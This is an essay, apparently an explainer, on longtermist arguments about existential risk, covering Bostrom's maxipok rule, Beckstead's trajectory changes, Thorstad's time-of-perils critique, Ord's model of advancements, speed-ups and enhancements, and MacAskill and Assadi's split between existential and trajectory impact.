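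Bostrom then considered a future of simulated minds, for which his lower estimate was 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He gave that estimate only a 1% chance of being right. Even then, he said, reducing existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. His inputs give 10³⁰ lives, which is ten billion times as many. The error hardly affects his argument, but it suggests how poorly anyone grasps numbers this large.

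The calculation has a more important gap. Bostrom says the loss from a catastrophe depends on how much value there would be without it, but he then uses estimates of humanity's *potential*. These are the same only if humanity would fulfil its potential after avoiding catastrophe. If it would typically achieve only a quarter of that potential, the cautious estimate falls from 100 million lives to 25 million. Reducing existential risk would still do far more good than most ordinary charity, but three-quarters of the possible value would be missing from futures that maxipok counts as OK.

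Elsewhere in the 2012 paper, Bostrom gives a better reason for concentrating on survival and leaving much of the rest to later generations. He says we may be badly confused about what is valuable, so we should keep our options open. A future humanity with more knowledge, more power and better ways of cooperating could work out what to aim for and then do it. This could justify maxipok even for someone who thinks that OK outcomes vary greatly in value, if our descendants are better placed than we are to choose among them. But Bostrom adds an important condition, which is that their values must not become corrupted. Someone worried about that condition could accept his reasoning and still want to work on improving the long-term future as well as on ensuring survival.

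### If only existing people count

In 2003, Bostrom reached a different conclusion for utilitarians with a person-affecting view, who don't count it as a loss when possible people never exist.

If nobody alive today will survive long enough to benefit from settling space, sudden extinction would deprive each of us of the rest of an ordinary lifetime. Bostrom estimated this loss at about 40 years each for some six billion people. That is an immense disaster, but he thought it comparable to world poverty, hunger and disease. A person-affecting utilitarian should then treat existential risk as one very important cause among several and consider carefully where their own efforts would do the most good.

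However, Bostrom thought there was at least a 1% chance that some existing people would live to see the benefits, perhaps because medicine learned to stop ageing. They might then enjoy billions of years of life. Survival would therefore matter enormously even on a person-affecting view, but so would fast technological progress, because people who die of old age in the meantime miss out. A person-affecting utilitarian has to balance safety against speed, whereas a total utilitarian should choose safety whenever the two conflict.

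Bostrom returned to that balance in his 2026 paper, which asks when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the simplest version the only options are to launch it now or never. Without it, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, giving them about 1,400 years. Launching therefore raises their life expectancy if

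(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. The condition holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence extended people's remaining lives only to 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be about 33%.

Once Bostrom allows for waiting while researchers make the technology safer, some delay is often worthwhile, but usually less than ten years unless the initial danger is very high and progress on safety is slow. This is far shorter than the ten million years of delay he accepts for a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk. The two conclusions differ almost entirely because they count different people's interests.

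In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom says that existential risks "emerge as a central concern in the impersonal perspective", the perspective the 2012 rule was written for. He explains in a note posted with the paper that he had planned to analyse timing from that perspective too, but set it aside for future work that "might never get done". He also warns that his results don't settle which timing would be best all things considered. The paper therefore shouldn't be read as a retreat from maxipok.

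### Tiny chances of enormous value

Many people feel that something must have gone wrong when reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point outweighs saving a billion lives. Beckstead and Thomas show why this problem is hard to avoid in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023).

They imagine that you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that has a 99.9% chance of giving you ten years. He then offers a hundred years at 99.9% of that chance, and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and barely lowers the odds, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 swaps, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night.

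Beckstead and Thomas call someone who would make every swap *reckless*. Such a person would give up any certain good for a tiny chance of something big enough. Someone who stops along the way is *timid*, because at some point they won't accept a slightly lower chance of winning, however much bigger the prize gets. The only other option is to hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last isn't better than the first. This rejects transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has to accept recklessness, timidity or a failure of transitivity.

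Total utilitarians who maximise expected value are reckless, because they place no limit on how much good extra happy lives can add. Beckstead suggested in his 2013 dissertation that this might explain some of the resistance to work on existential risk. Trying to prevent human extinction can seem like a long shot, similar to the devil's last ticket. He also showed that, under some weak further assumptions, reckless people must prefer any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, to any finite good. Bostrom acknowledged in a note to his 2012 paper that infinite values and extremely small chances raise unresolved problems for theories like his.

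Timidity also has problems. Beckstead describes two bets on a coin toss. The first gives ten trillion years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads and two hours of misery on tails. If ten trillion years is already very close to the most value a life could have, a timid person has to turn down the second bet to avoid the risk of one extra hour of misery. Timid theories can also make the importance of helping people here depend on how many good lives there are in galaxies we can never reach.

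If we ignore every outcome whose probability is below some threshold, we may ignore benefits that are likely overall. Ten years of happy life could go in countless slightly different ways, each extremely unlikely. If we list them separately, we ignore them all, even when the overall chance of getting ten happy years is 50%. Beckstead and Thomas describe a version of this rule that avoids the problem by nearly ignoring only the unusually good and bad ends of the range of outcomes, but it is still timid.

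Beckstead's practical answer in 2013 was to use ordinary expected value for finite outcomes and provisionally assume that whatever is best for the far future also gives us our best chance of achieving anything infinitely good. If that assumption failed, he would switch to a timid approach when weighing infinite possibilities against finite ones. He knew that this combination was inconsistent. Mathematicians were in a similar position with Cantor's set theory, which they kept using for years after finding contradictions in it because they had nothing better and knew roughly which uses to avoid.

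This is a serious objection to Bostrom's most extreme example, but a much weaker one to maxipok. If existential risk this century is anywhere near the 10 to 20% that Bostrom reported as typical, a cut of one percentage point is not a tiny change in probability. Any one donor or researcher will achieve much less than that. But a thousand projects that each cut the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point would together cut it by one point, and it would be odd to reject every one of them as too small. In a working paper covered by *Summary*, Petra Kosonen likewise argues that longtermism can hold even if small probabilities are discounted.

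Timidity could even favour maxipok over attempts to improve the future. Suppose there is a limit to how valuable the future can be, and a future that goes well comes close to it. Losing that future would still destroy nearly all the value possible. But small improvements to it might have negligible value, as Beckstead noticed. Total utilitarians don't have this reason to neglect small improvements.

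### If the danger never passes

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that, across a range of assumptions, the more danger humanity is in, the less valuable it is to reduce that danger. This seems counterintuitive, but his reason is that a humanity that escapes one danger will soon face another.

His starting point is a simple model by Toby Ord and Tom Adamczewski. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, and the chance of extinction is the same in every century. If that chance is 20%, the expected number of centuries we will get through, counting this one, is

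0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4

A project that raises our chance of surviving this century from 80% to 81% increases the total from 4 to 4.05 centuries' worth of value, a gain of five years' worth. In Bostrom's billion-year example, one percentage point is worth ten million years.

Eliminating this century's risk would increase the total from four centuries to five. If the risk were 1% per century instead, the total would go from 99 to 100. The gain is one century in both cases because we would face the usual risk again afterwards. That is a very large benefit by ordinary standards, but it isn't astronomical.

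The calculation changes if the danger is temporary. The next table gives the value of the same project, which cuts this century's risk from 20% to 19%, under different assumptions about later centuries.

| Risk in later centuries | Value of the project, in centuries |
|---|---|
| 20% per century forever | 0.05 |
| 1% per century | 1 |
| 0.01% per century | 100 |
| 20% for ten more centuries, then 0.01% | About 11 |

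Thorstad uses the term "time of perils" for the view that risk is high now but will soon become very low. The table shows why both "soon" and "very low" matter. A fall to 1% isn't nearly enough for astronomical value, and if the fall comes late, much of the benefit is lost because humanity probably won't survive until then.

Bostrom gave several reasons in 2012 for expecting very low existential risk once humanity reaches technological maturity in good shape. A disaster on one planet couldn't kill everyone if there were self-sustaining colonies elsewhere. There would be fewer dangerous technologies left to discover. People would also have superintelligent help in foreseeing threats, and might have solved the problem of global cooperation. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) argues that the case for a time of perils, a period of high risk followed by much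 lower risk, isn't strong enough unless it appeals to AI.

The time of perils hypothesis can dominate the calculation even if we aren't confident in it. A 10% chance that the third row of the table is right adds ten centuries to the project's expected value, 200 times as much as the project is worth if the risk stays at 20%. This seems a good reply to anyone who thinks Thorstad has shown that reducing risk has little value. Its weakness is that the project's estimated value then depends mostly on the probability we give to a very safe distant future, about which we have hardly any evidence.

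Permanently high risk doesn't strengthen the case for improving the future over preventing catastrophe, because extinction cuts short the benefits of both. If the risk is always 20% per century, making every future century 1% better adds the value of 0.04 of a century, slightly less than the 0.05 from cutting this century's risk by one percentage point. Thorstad's argument mainly challenges the enormous numbers that longtermists use when they compare either kind of work with helping people today.

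Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, adds that people estimating the value of reducing risk often ignore background risks and changes in population. They also tend to confuse the risk over one period with the total risk over all time. Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives, for example, assumes that humanity lasts a billion years. To have even a one-in-three chance of lasting that long, humanity would need an average extinction risk of only about one in ten million per century.

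## Beckstead's trajectory changes and Bostrom's reply

Bostrom argued for maxipok by comparing preventing existential catastrophe with settling space sooner and with helping people today. In May 2013, in his Rutgers University dissertation and a blog post, Beckstead pointed out that Bostrom had given no argument for preferring catastrophe prevention to making smaller improvements that last, which would also help the far future. Bostrom replied to the blog post by email.

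### The future as a set of graphs

Beckstead called the thing that such improvements alter the world's "development trajectory", or trajectory for short. It is a rough summary of how the future will unfold. He suggests picturing a set of graphs, each with time along the bottom. One might show how rich people are, another how happy they are, and others how far science and culture have developed. There is also a graph of how well things are going overall at each moment. (Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, later kept only that last one.)

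He then distinguishes three kinds of benefit of a good deed. Suppose a doctor cures a child's blindness. The *proximate benefits* are the fairly quick and predictable ones we normally think of, such as the child being able to see. The child may also grow up to be a more productive worker, making the country's economy grow very slightly faster and some later invention arrive a moment earlier. This benefit comes from *speeding up development*, which moves the world along the same trajectory more quickly. A *trajectory change* instead puts the world on a different trajectory. The difference may be slight or enormous, and Beckstead's extreme example is preventing an existential catastrophe.

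A contributor to the EA Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good, objected that speeding up development is also a trajectory change because it makes part of a graph steeper. Taken literally, this is correct. Ord notes that if we treat history as a path through a space of possible conditions, we must choose whether two histories that follow the same path at different speeds have the same trajectory. Beckstead's division between speeding up development and changing its trajectory makes sense only if they do.

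### Keyboards, constitutions and dolphins

Social scientists call an outcome path-dependent when it could easily have turned out differently, but something in the past settled it and it would now be hard to change. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. The layout suited early typewriter makers, many people learned it, and everyone now benefits from using the same one. A better layout might exist, but switching would be inconvenient. Beckstead uses the keyboard to introduce the idea, then says he is interested in effects that last much longer than those in the usual examples.

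A trajectory change also has to be historically contingent, meaning that it wouldn't have happened anyway. The light bulb fails this test because someone else would have invented it later if Thomas Edison hadn't, so his contribution was mostly proximate benefits and slightly faster progress. Beckstead thinks the same is probably true of computers, candles and wheelbarrows.

The US Constitution qualifies as a trajectory change. The particular group of men who deliberated over it could easily have produced a different document. It now shapes American government, and the difficulty of amending it partly protects the original choice. Early Christianity is Beckstead's most ambitious example. He counts the death of Jesus and the letters of Paul as trajectory changes because a dominant world religion might never have contained exactly those moral ideas, and they still influence people who have never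 read Paul.

Beckstead counts even small lasting changes as trajectory changes. His smallest example is the loss of a species of dolphin that people really loved. The loss would last without anyone enforcing it, and the rest of the world could carry on almost as before.

These examples illustrate the idea well, but they are weak evidence that anyone can change the *very* long-term future. Christianity has lasted about 2,000 years, which is one five-millionth of ten billion years. Beckstead accepts that the far future is unlikely to inherit many of our institutions unchanged. He also accepts that future people could generally solve for themselves the problems we could solve for them now.

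He gives two reasons why they might not. Their values may have changed, so that they no longer see a problem where we would. Or some standard may have become so entrenched that replacing it would not be worth the trouble. In the online discussion that followed, he added the case of a legal system that unfairly favours some groups and requires a large supermajority for any reform. If reformers never win that supermajority, the future stays somewhat worse than it could have been.

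One reader replied that our descendants will be far more capable than we are and can change anything they dislike, but nobody can undo extinction. The only exception would be something like an unbreakable tyranny, which is an existential risk anyway. Beckstead answered that a permanent flaw counts as an existential catastrophe only if it is drastic. But he later apologised for not acknowledging that people would probably detect and repair most flaws, provided they had the right values. This large concession makes values by far the most promising place to look for small changes that last.

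### What a millionth is worth

The importance of all this depends on how long the future might be. Beckstead gives humanity at least a 1% chance of lasting a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1% chance of lasting 100 trillion years. The expected length of our future is therefore at least

0.01 × 0.01 × 100 trillion = 10 billion years

Beckstead assumes that the average future century will be at least as good as this one, which lets him estimate the future's value from its length. Like Bostrom, he counts value equally whenever it occurs and adds it up, in his case across periods of history.

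Beckstead uses a story to defend adding up the value of each period. World leaders decide to build an asteroid deflection system, mostly for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that people in a region of space and time we can't reach planted life on Earth, and that a great many of these people lived wonderful lives long ago. It would be very odd for the leaders to conclude that the universe has already had plenty of value and that the system now matters much less.

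On these assumptions, cutting existential risk by one in a million adds 10,000 expected years of civilisation. Making this century go twice as well would add only one century's worth of value, and Beckstead thought we could speed up development by decades at best.

He also thought humanity could reduce the risk by one in a million. The chance that a ten-kilometre asteroid will hit the Earth in any given century is itself about one in a million, and an impact of that size may have killed the dinosaurs. Astronomers have tracked the vast majority of large asteroids near us, so we could probably deflect one if it were on course to hit. Governments have also cut their nuclear arsenals and set up programmes to detect new diseases.

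But the same calculation applies to any change that adds a millionth to the value of the whole future. Beckstead suggests that teaching the next generation slightly better moral values might add a similar fraction without preventing a catastrophe, if the effects lasted.

| Change | Worth, in years at today's quality |
|---|---|
| This century goes twice as well | 100 |
| Existential risk falls by one in a million | 10,000 |
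| The whole future goes one millionth better | 10,000 |
| The next thousand years go one millionth better | 0.001 (about nine hours) |

An improvement that fades after a thousand years is worth almost nothing on this scale. Extinction is permanent, but a slightly better moral code lasts only if every later generation keeps it. If the code had a one-in-a-thousand chance of lasting to the end and otherwise soon faded, it would be worth about ten years. Beckstead had real examples of people reducing existential risk, but no comparable evidence that anyone could make the whole future a millionth better.

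### The fifth step

In the blog post, Beckstead set out Bostrom's argument in six steps:

1. We should expect humanity's future influence to be astronomically great.
2. If so, the expected value of the future is astronomically great.
3. If the future is worth that much, what matters most is maximising humanity's long-term potential.
4. Some of our actions reduce existential risk by more than a ridiculously small amount.
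5. If what matters most is maximising humanity's potential, and some of our actions reduce existential risk by that much, then the best thing to do depends primarily on how our actions affect existential risk.
6. Therefore, the best thing to do depends primarily on how our actions affect existential risk.

Beckstead objects to step 5. That step would be true if reducing existential risk were the most effective way to increase humanity's potential, but the first four steps don't support that claim. Someone could replace "reduce existential risk" with "improve humanity's values" in steps 4 to 6 and conclude, just as validly, that values are what matter.

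Bostrom's defenders might reply that extinction is a far bigger problem than slightly bad values. Beckstead agrees, but says this is only a weak argument for working to prevent extinction, because it leaves out how hard each problem is and how many people are already working on it. Suppose one project has a one-in-ten-million chance of preventing an otherwise certain extinction, and another has a one-in-five chance of making the whole future a millionth better. In expectation, the first adds one ten-millionth of the future's value, and the second adds twice as much.

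He therefore replaces the last three steps. He argues that some of our actions change the world's trajectory by more than a ridiculously small amount, so the best thing to do depends primarily on how our actions change it. Since preventing an existential catastrophe is one way of changing the trajectory, anyone who accepts Bostrom's conclusion should accept this one too. Beckstead calls the new version "strictly more plausible" but admits it is less focused. In a 2014 post for the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford research group, he repeated these steps and said that the astronomical waste argument really shows that effects on the distant future far outweigh purely short-term ones. That broader claim has become the standard one. Greaves and Tarsney cite the opening pages of the dissertation for it in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*.

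The objection succeeds against the argument as Beckstead states it, because that argument doesn't single out existential risk. It doesn't follow that small trajectory changes are better targets, and Beckstead never said they were. His own case for trajectory changes relies on existential risk. He argues that reducing it is better than both providing proximate benefits and speeding up development, and then points out that it is one of a larger class of trajectory changes. The others need not be good targets, even if reducing existential risk is the best one. Beckstead still thought existential risk was potentially the most attractive area to work on.

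### Broad and targeted strategies

If small trajectory changes matter, people who want to help the far future may need to do quite different things. Beckstead describes a spectrum of strategies from very targeted, such as stopping a particular asteroid, to very broad, such as economic growth and better education for talented young people. The last two are broad because they help the far future mostly through ripple effects that nobody can foresee. Teaching children to be good stewards of the future is somewhere in between.

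Beckstead thought the possibility of small trajectory changes favoured broad strategies. We can list the largest existential risks and look for ways to reduce each of them, but there are too many possible small improvements to list, and nobody could predict the effects of most of them. For example, nobody alive at the time could have foreseen the effects of Jesus's life. The framers of the US Constitution knew their decision was important, but it would still have been hard to say in advance which measures an altruist should have pushed for. Beckstead's general advice is that the worse we are at predicting something, the less our plans should depend on specific predictions about it. He suggests improving education, parenting, science and politics, or spreading humanitarian values, in the hope of many small improvements that no one planned.

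If we can't predict the effects, it isn't obvious why we should expect them to be good. For wisdom and humanitarian values, a plausible reason is that wiser and kinder people should make better decisions about whatever comes up. The case for growth is much less clear. Beckstead tries a rough calculation in which getting through a dangerous century one year faster slightly reduces the chance of a nuclear war. He assumes a 1% chance of a war between major nuclear powers, a 1% chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1% chance that a major nuclear war causes extinction. If the faster century lowers the first chance by a hundredth of its value, the risk of extinction falls by 10⁻⁸, which is worth 100 expected years. He accepts that someone else might make an equally good estimate in which the same year of progress loses 100 expected years, and insists only that the effects are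 unlikely to cancel out.

Thinking in terms of ripple effects can also lead to uncomfortable conclusions. Beckstead suggests that saving a life in a poor country may have much smaller ripple effects than saving one in a rich country, and believes that preventing suffering in factory farms has very few effects on the far future.

The EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* gives several historical arguments for broad work. Beckstead imagines someone in 1500 who reads a novel about telephones and wants people in the future to have fast long-distance communication. Drafting telephone designs would be a waste of time, and it would be more sensible to become a teacher or resist political and religious threats to science. The essayist Gwern Branwen imagines someone in England in 1500 who worries about the end of the world and so spends a lifetime researching the Devil.

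Ord replies that the comparison with 1500 is misleading. Most existential risk now comes from technologies developed since about the mid-twentieth century, so we have definite targets that earlier generations lacked. Broad work also already receives tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted work. This seems to me a strong reply if the aim is to prevent extinction, but it is less useful to someone who wants to improve the values of the far future, because that aim offers no target as definite as a warhead or a virus.

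"Broad" can also mean either having many causal paths or having many steps. Promoting peace is broad in both senses, since it could reduce existential risk in countless ways, each involving a long chain of events. Some people use "broad" only for having many paths and "indirect" for having many steps. Beckstead worried about the steps in both targeted and broad approaches, because targeted plans are often speculative and hard to carry out, and explanations of how ordinary good works lead to lasting changes are also very speculative.

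### Bostrom's email

Beckstead sent Bostrom the post before publishing it, and Bostrom suggested printing his reply alongside it. Bostrom opened his reply with a joke at philosophers' expense. He said we can keep weakening a principle to make it more likely to be true, until we arrive at something like "do what is best", and a well-trained analytic philosopher could stop there, "having achieved perfect sterility". To get something useful, he said, we have to look at the world as well as at our concepts.

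This is a fair warning about Beckstead's method, but his revised principle still offers some guidance, because it ranks lasting effects above both immediate effects and speed for its own sake. Maxipok's guidance is clearer, but that is an advantage only if the guidance is right.

Bostrom next argued that his definition of existential catastrophe already covers many trajectory changes, as Beckstead had said in his dissertation. They still disagreed about changes that make the future a hundredth or a millionth better or worse.

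Bostrom then said that his concept works best if the likely futures fall fairly sharply into two groups, very good ones and very bad ones. If there is instead a wide range of roughly equally plausible futures whose quality varies continuously, we need a more complicated calculation. In favour of two groups, he noted that extinction is "quite dichotomous". He also mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time.

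Whether preventing catastrophe or improving other futures could add more value depends partly on how good those other futures are. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe that leaves nothing of value. If all other futures are worth between 99 and 100 units, with an average of 99.5, eliminating the risk would add about 20 units, while raising every other future to 100 would add only 0.4. If the other futures are instead spread evenly between 20 and 100 units, with an average of 60, eliminating the risk would add 12 units and raising the others to 100 would add 32. These are the largest possible gains, not estimates of what anyone could achieve.

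Bostrom conceded that a more careful analysis should include effects that the simple concept leaves out. He called reducing the chance of futures that are worse than nothing "obviously important". He also accepted that, in at least some scenarios, global values and coordination might vary more or less continuously, and the value of the long-term outcome might vary with them. How much this matters depends partly on unsettled questions about what is valuable, so we also need a good way of handling moral uncertainty. He thought a promising goal for everyone was a civilisation that could be trusted to resolve such uncertainty where possible and to find widely acceptable compromises where it wasn't.

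Finally, Bostrom said that maxipok doesn't favour direct methods such as asteroid defence, since indirect work might reduce existential risk more. Beckstead added a note to the post to make this clear. Bostrom's point weakens the link Beckstead had drawn between small trajectory changes and broad strategies, because someone who follows maxipok might also decide to work on education or peace.

Beckstead agreed that the key question was whether advanced civilisations could end up in many different lasting states or would converge on something close to the best. The more confident we are in convergence, the more useful the concept of existential risk becomes. But he thought we would have to be *highly* confident in convergence before the astronomical waste argument alone could justify prioritising existential risk reduction over other trajectory changes.

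He seems right about that. In the example, suppose there is a three-in-four chance that surviving futures are all nearly perfect and a one-in-four chance that they are spread out. Eliminating the risk would then add about 18 units on average, and perfecting the other futures about 8. That difference could easily disappear if eliminating the risk turned out to be three times harder. *Beyond Existential Risk* later named Bostrom's two-group assumption "Dichotomy" and tested it at length.

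### How "trajectory change" changed its meaning

Beckstead counted preventing extinction as a trajectory change, but many later writers don't. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill distinguishes "ensuring civilisational survival" from making a "positive trajectory change". A review in City Journal explains the difference using a line on a graph, which survival makes longer and a positive trajectory change makes higher.

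MacAskill defended this division in a 2023 online discussion of Ord's *Shaping Humanity's Longterm Trajectory*. He thought humanity would probably either die out fairly soon or last for an extremely long time, so it makes sense to focus on drastic changes in how long it lasts. But he thought the average quality of the future could fall anywhere between the best and the worst possible, so he saw no reason to consider only drastic changes in quality. His example was a world run by people who care about satisfying preferences and might never want to switch, when a world run by people who care about happiness would have been better.

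Ord answered that locking in the wrong moral system forever might itself be an existential catastrophe. For an example that wasn't one, MacAskill might need a change that was smaller or only partly locked in. Bostrom had made much the same point to Beckstead ten years earlier.

Other writers use "trajectory change" only for improvements that don't work by preventing an existential catastrophe of any kind. MacAskill uses the term more broadly, to include preventing catastrophes that humanity would survive.

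| Project | Beckstead (2013) | MacAskill (2022) | Narrowest use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent an asteroid from killing everyone | Yes | No | No |
| Prevent a permanent worldwide tyranny | Yes | Yes | No |
| Make the values of the far future slightly better | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) draws a different distinction, between making good futures even better and avoiding futures of roughly zero value. His examples of the latter are human extinction and a takeover by misaligned AI.

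The EA Forum's reference entry *Trajectory change* mixes the meanings of the term. It defines a trajectory change as a persistent change to total value at every point in the long-term future, then counts reducing existential risk as one kind. One reader reasonably asked whether reducing existential risk fits that definition. Another, William Kiely, wrote on the Forum about a change that makes people worse off for a few decades but prepares humanity better for existential risks. He wanted to call this a positive trajectory change, but thought that neither the entry's definition nor MacAskill's allowed it.

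The shift in meaning makes the dissertation easy to misread. Beckstead claims that positive trajectory changes matter most, and his main evidence is how much good we could do by preventing extinction. A reader who has the narrowest meaning of "trajectory change" in mind may take his claim as advice to neglect extinction.

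## How to compare a safer future with a better one

Whether preventing catastrophe is better than improving the futures that escape it depends partly on how much value each would add. Ord's *Shaping Humanity's Longterm Trajectory* gives a way to calculate this. He draws a curve whose height at each time is the value that exists then, so the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. The value of an action is the area under the curve with the action minus the area under the curve without it.

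The total value of the future equals its average value per year multiplied by its length in years. If this year is worth 1 unit, and humanity lasts another million years worth 8 units each on average, the future is worth 8 million units. A future could be more valuable because it is longer or because its average year is better. A future that is a thousand times as long and a thousand times as good per year is worth a million times as much.

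Ord assumes that we can assign value to particular times and add it up. Total utilitarianism fits this assumption, and so does a theory on which each extra person alive at a given moment adds less value than the last. A theory on which a future's value is the average welfare of everyone who ever lives doesn't fit, because the value of a new life would depend on how well people lived thousands of years earlier. Ord also counts equal benefits equally whenever they occur, and leaves out any part of morality that isn't about the value of outcomes, such as unbreakable rules.

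### Four ways to change the curve

Ord describes four idealised changes, all small and permanent. In the examples below, the future lasts T = 1,000,000 years. A year is worth N = 1 unit now, M = 8 units on average and Z = 10 units at the end.

An *advancement* shifts the whole curve to the left, so that humanity reaches every later stage d years sooner. If something outside our control, such as the death of the Sun, fixes the date when humanity ends, the advancement adds roughly

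(Z − N) × d

A one-year advancement skips one year at today's level, worth 1 unit, and adds a year at the final level, worth 10, for a gain of 9 units. Everything in between still happens, only a year earlier, so the gain doesn't depend on how long the future lasts.

An advancement can also be harmful. If humanity will die out because of a technology it invents, inventing that technology a year sooner means it loses a year at today's level and gains nothing. The result is −N × d, or minus 1 unit. Ord adds that the advancement might still be worthwhile if humanity also skipped some of the danger it would have faced in the missing year.

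Settling space sooner, the subject of Bostrom's 2003 argument, is a temporary advancement, because the stars will burn out on the same schedule either way. Its value depends on how good things are when the effect stops. The ideal advancement would end when humanity reaches its best period.

With a *speed-up*, humanity follows the same course g times as fast for the rest of its history. If the end date is fixed, the value added is about

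(Z − M) × (1 − 1/g) × T

With a 1% speed-up (g = 1.01), humanity completes its million-year course about 9,900 years early and spends the remaining years at the final level. Each of those years is worth 2 units more than an average year, so the gain is about 19,800 units. If the speed-up also brings the end forward, humanity instead loses about 9,900 average years, worth about 79,200 units.

Beckstead's "speeding up development" covers both advancements and speed-ups, but true speed-ups may be very rare. Agriculture made progress much faster, but people invented it independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably only made it happen earlier. The phonetic alphabet, which people invented only once, is a better candidate. In online comments on Ord's chapter, MacAskill doubted that anyone could speed up the whole of a very long future. At some point progress will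 level off or reach a physical limit, and an apparent speed-up will then turn out to have been an advancement.

A *gain* makes every future year better by the same amount, h, and so adds h × T in total. If h is 0.01 units, the total is 10,000 units. Saving Beckstead's dolphins would be a gain if a species has value in itself for as long as it exists. But if the dolphins matter because people enjoy them, a larger human population will benefit more from them, and saving them is closer to the last of Ord's four changes.

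That change is an *enhancement*, which multiplies the value of every future year by some factor k. It adds

(k − 1) × M × T

so a 1% enhancement is worth 80,000 units. Ord's examples include a better quality of life for everyone and better moral understanding, which could lead people to make better decisions throughout the future.

These sums are right only if nobody would have made the same improvement later. Suppose our descendants would have made the 1% enhancement in 10,000 years. Then we have improved only the first 10,000 years, and even if those are as good as the average year, we have added 800 units instead of 80,000. Ord thinks this is a serious problem for many proposed enhancements. The ones most likely to avoid this problem involve lock-in, where civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely to leave, for instance because one set of values has become permanent.

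### Existential risk on the same graph

Ord models existential risk as a single danger close to the present and treats the future as worth nothing if the catastrophe happens. Raising the chance of avoiding it from 80% to 81% multiplies that chance by 81/80, or 1.0125. The effect is the same as a 1.25% enhancement:

(81/80 − 1) × M × T = 100,000 units

All the figures so far leave out the 80% chance that humanity gets this future. Including it would make each a fifth smaller but wouldn't change their order.

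On this scale, the foundation's Project A is equivalent to a 1.25% enhancement. Project B raises the value of surviving futures from 100 units to 102, which is a 2% enhancement, so it ranked higher.

The next table shows what happens to each change if the future is twice as long, or if it is the same length but the average and final years are twice as good.

| Change | Value in the example | Future twice as long | Later years twice as good |
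|---|---|---|---|
| One-year advancement, fixed end | 9 | 9 | 19 |
| One-year advancement, earlier end | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1% speed-up, fixed end | 19,800 | 39,600 | 39,600 |
| 1% speed-up, earlier end | −79,200 | −158,400 | −158,400 |
| Gain of 0.01 units a year | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 1% enhancement | 80,000 | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| Chance of survival up from 80% to 81% | 100,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |

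The value of enhancements and the value of existential risk reduction grow in exactly the same way as the future gets longer or better, so we can compare them without knowing how long the future will be or how good it will get. We only need to know which one multiplies the future's value by more.

Advancements do much worse in a long future, for the reason Bostrom gave in 2003. In the example, bringing everything forward by a year is worth 9 units, and improving the chance of survival by one part in a million is worth 8. Ord thinks reducing risk by that much is far easier, since a one-year advancement might take roughly a year of combined effort from everyone alive.

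MacAskill pointed out that some delays could be much longer than a year. A catastrophe that sent us back to pre-industrial technology might set humanity back by thousands of years. He estimated that if alien civilisations are also spreading through space, each year of delay may lose us about a millionth of the resources we could otherwise reach, so a thousand-year delay would lose us 0.1% of them. He thought this was less than we stand to lose from existential risks of our own making, but more than from natural ones.

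Advancements could also compete if value grew exponentially until the end. With growth of 2% a year, being a year ahead would make every future year 2% better, which is an enhancement. Ord and MacAskill both think such growth is very unlikely. MacAskill added that such a future would be so valuable that even a small chance of it might dominate the calculation. He said he hated this argument, which has the same structure as the devil's offers in Beckstead and Thomas's story.

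### Existential impact and trajectory impact

Real projects can change both the risk of catastrophe and the quality of the future. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Guive Assadi divide the benefit of any action into two parts. P is the chance that there is no existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if there isn't one. The letter x stands for the action and b for a baseline in which we waste the time or money. The gain is

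(Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb)

The first part is the action's *existential impact*, which comes from changing the probability of existential catastrophe. The second is its *trajectory impact*, which comes from changing how good the future is if no such catastrophe occurs.

If the foundation found a single project that had the effects of both A and B, its existential impact would be 0.01 × 100 = 1 and its trajectory impact would be 0.81 × 2 = 1.62. Separately, A and B are worth 1 and 1.6. The formula counts the extra 0.02 as trajectory impact, though it arises because the project also makes the improved future more likely.

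MacAskill and Assadi use the split to show how maxipok could do harm. In their Strong World Government case, advanced bioweapons give small terrorist groups the means to kill everyone. Governments could unite under a strong world government, which would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times.

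If the future without a world government is worth 1 when there is no catastrophe, the two parts are:

- existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01
- trajectory impact: 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05

Expected value falls from 0.99 to 0.95, so the total is −0.04. Under Maxipok, the world government is still the better choice. The break-even loss is 1%, so the world government would be worth having if it made the future only half a per cent worse. In general, the largest loss worth accepting is 1 − Pb/Px. If the risk of extinction were 20% and the government could eliminate it, a loss of up to 20% would be acceptable.

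The example depends heavily on the harm being permanent. If the government lasted for 10,000 years of a million-year future and had no effect afterwards, making those years 5% worse would reduce the future's total value by about 0.05%, far less than the 1% it saves. If the harm had a one-in-five chance of being permanent and otherwise soon faded, the expected loss would be about 1%, and the options would be about equally good.

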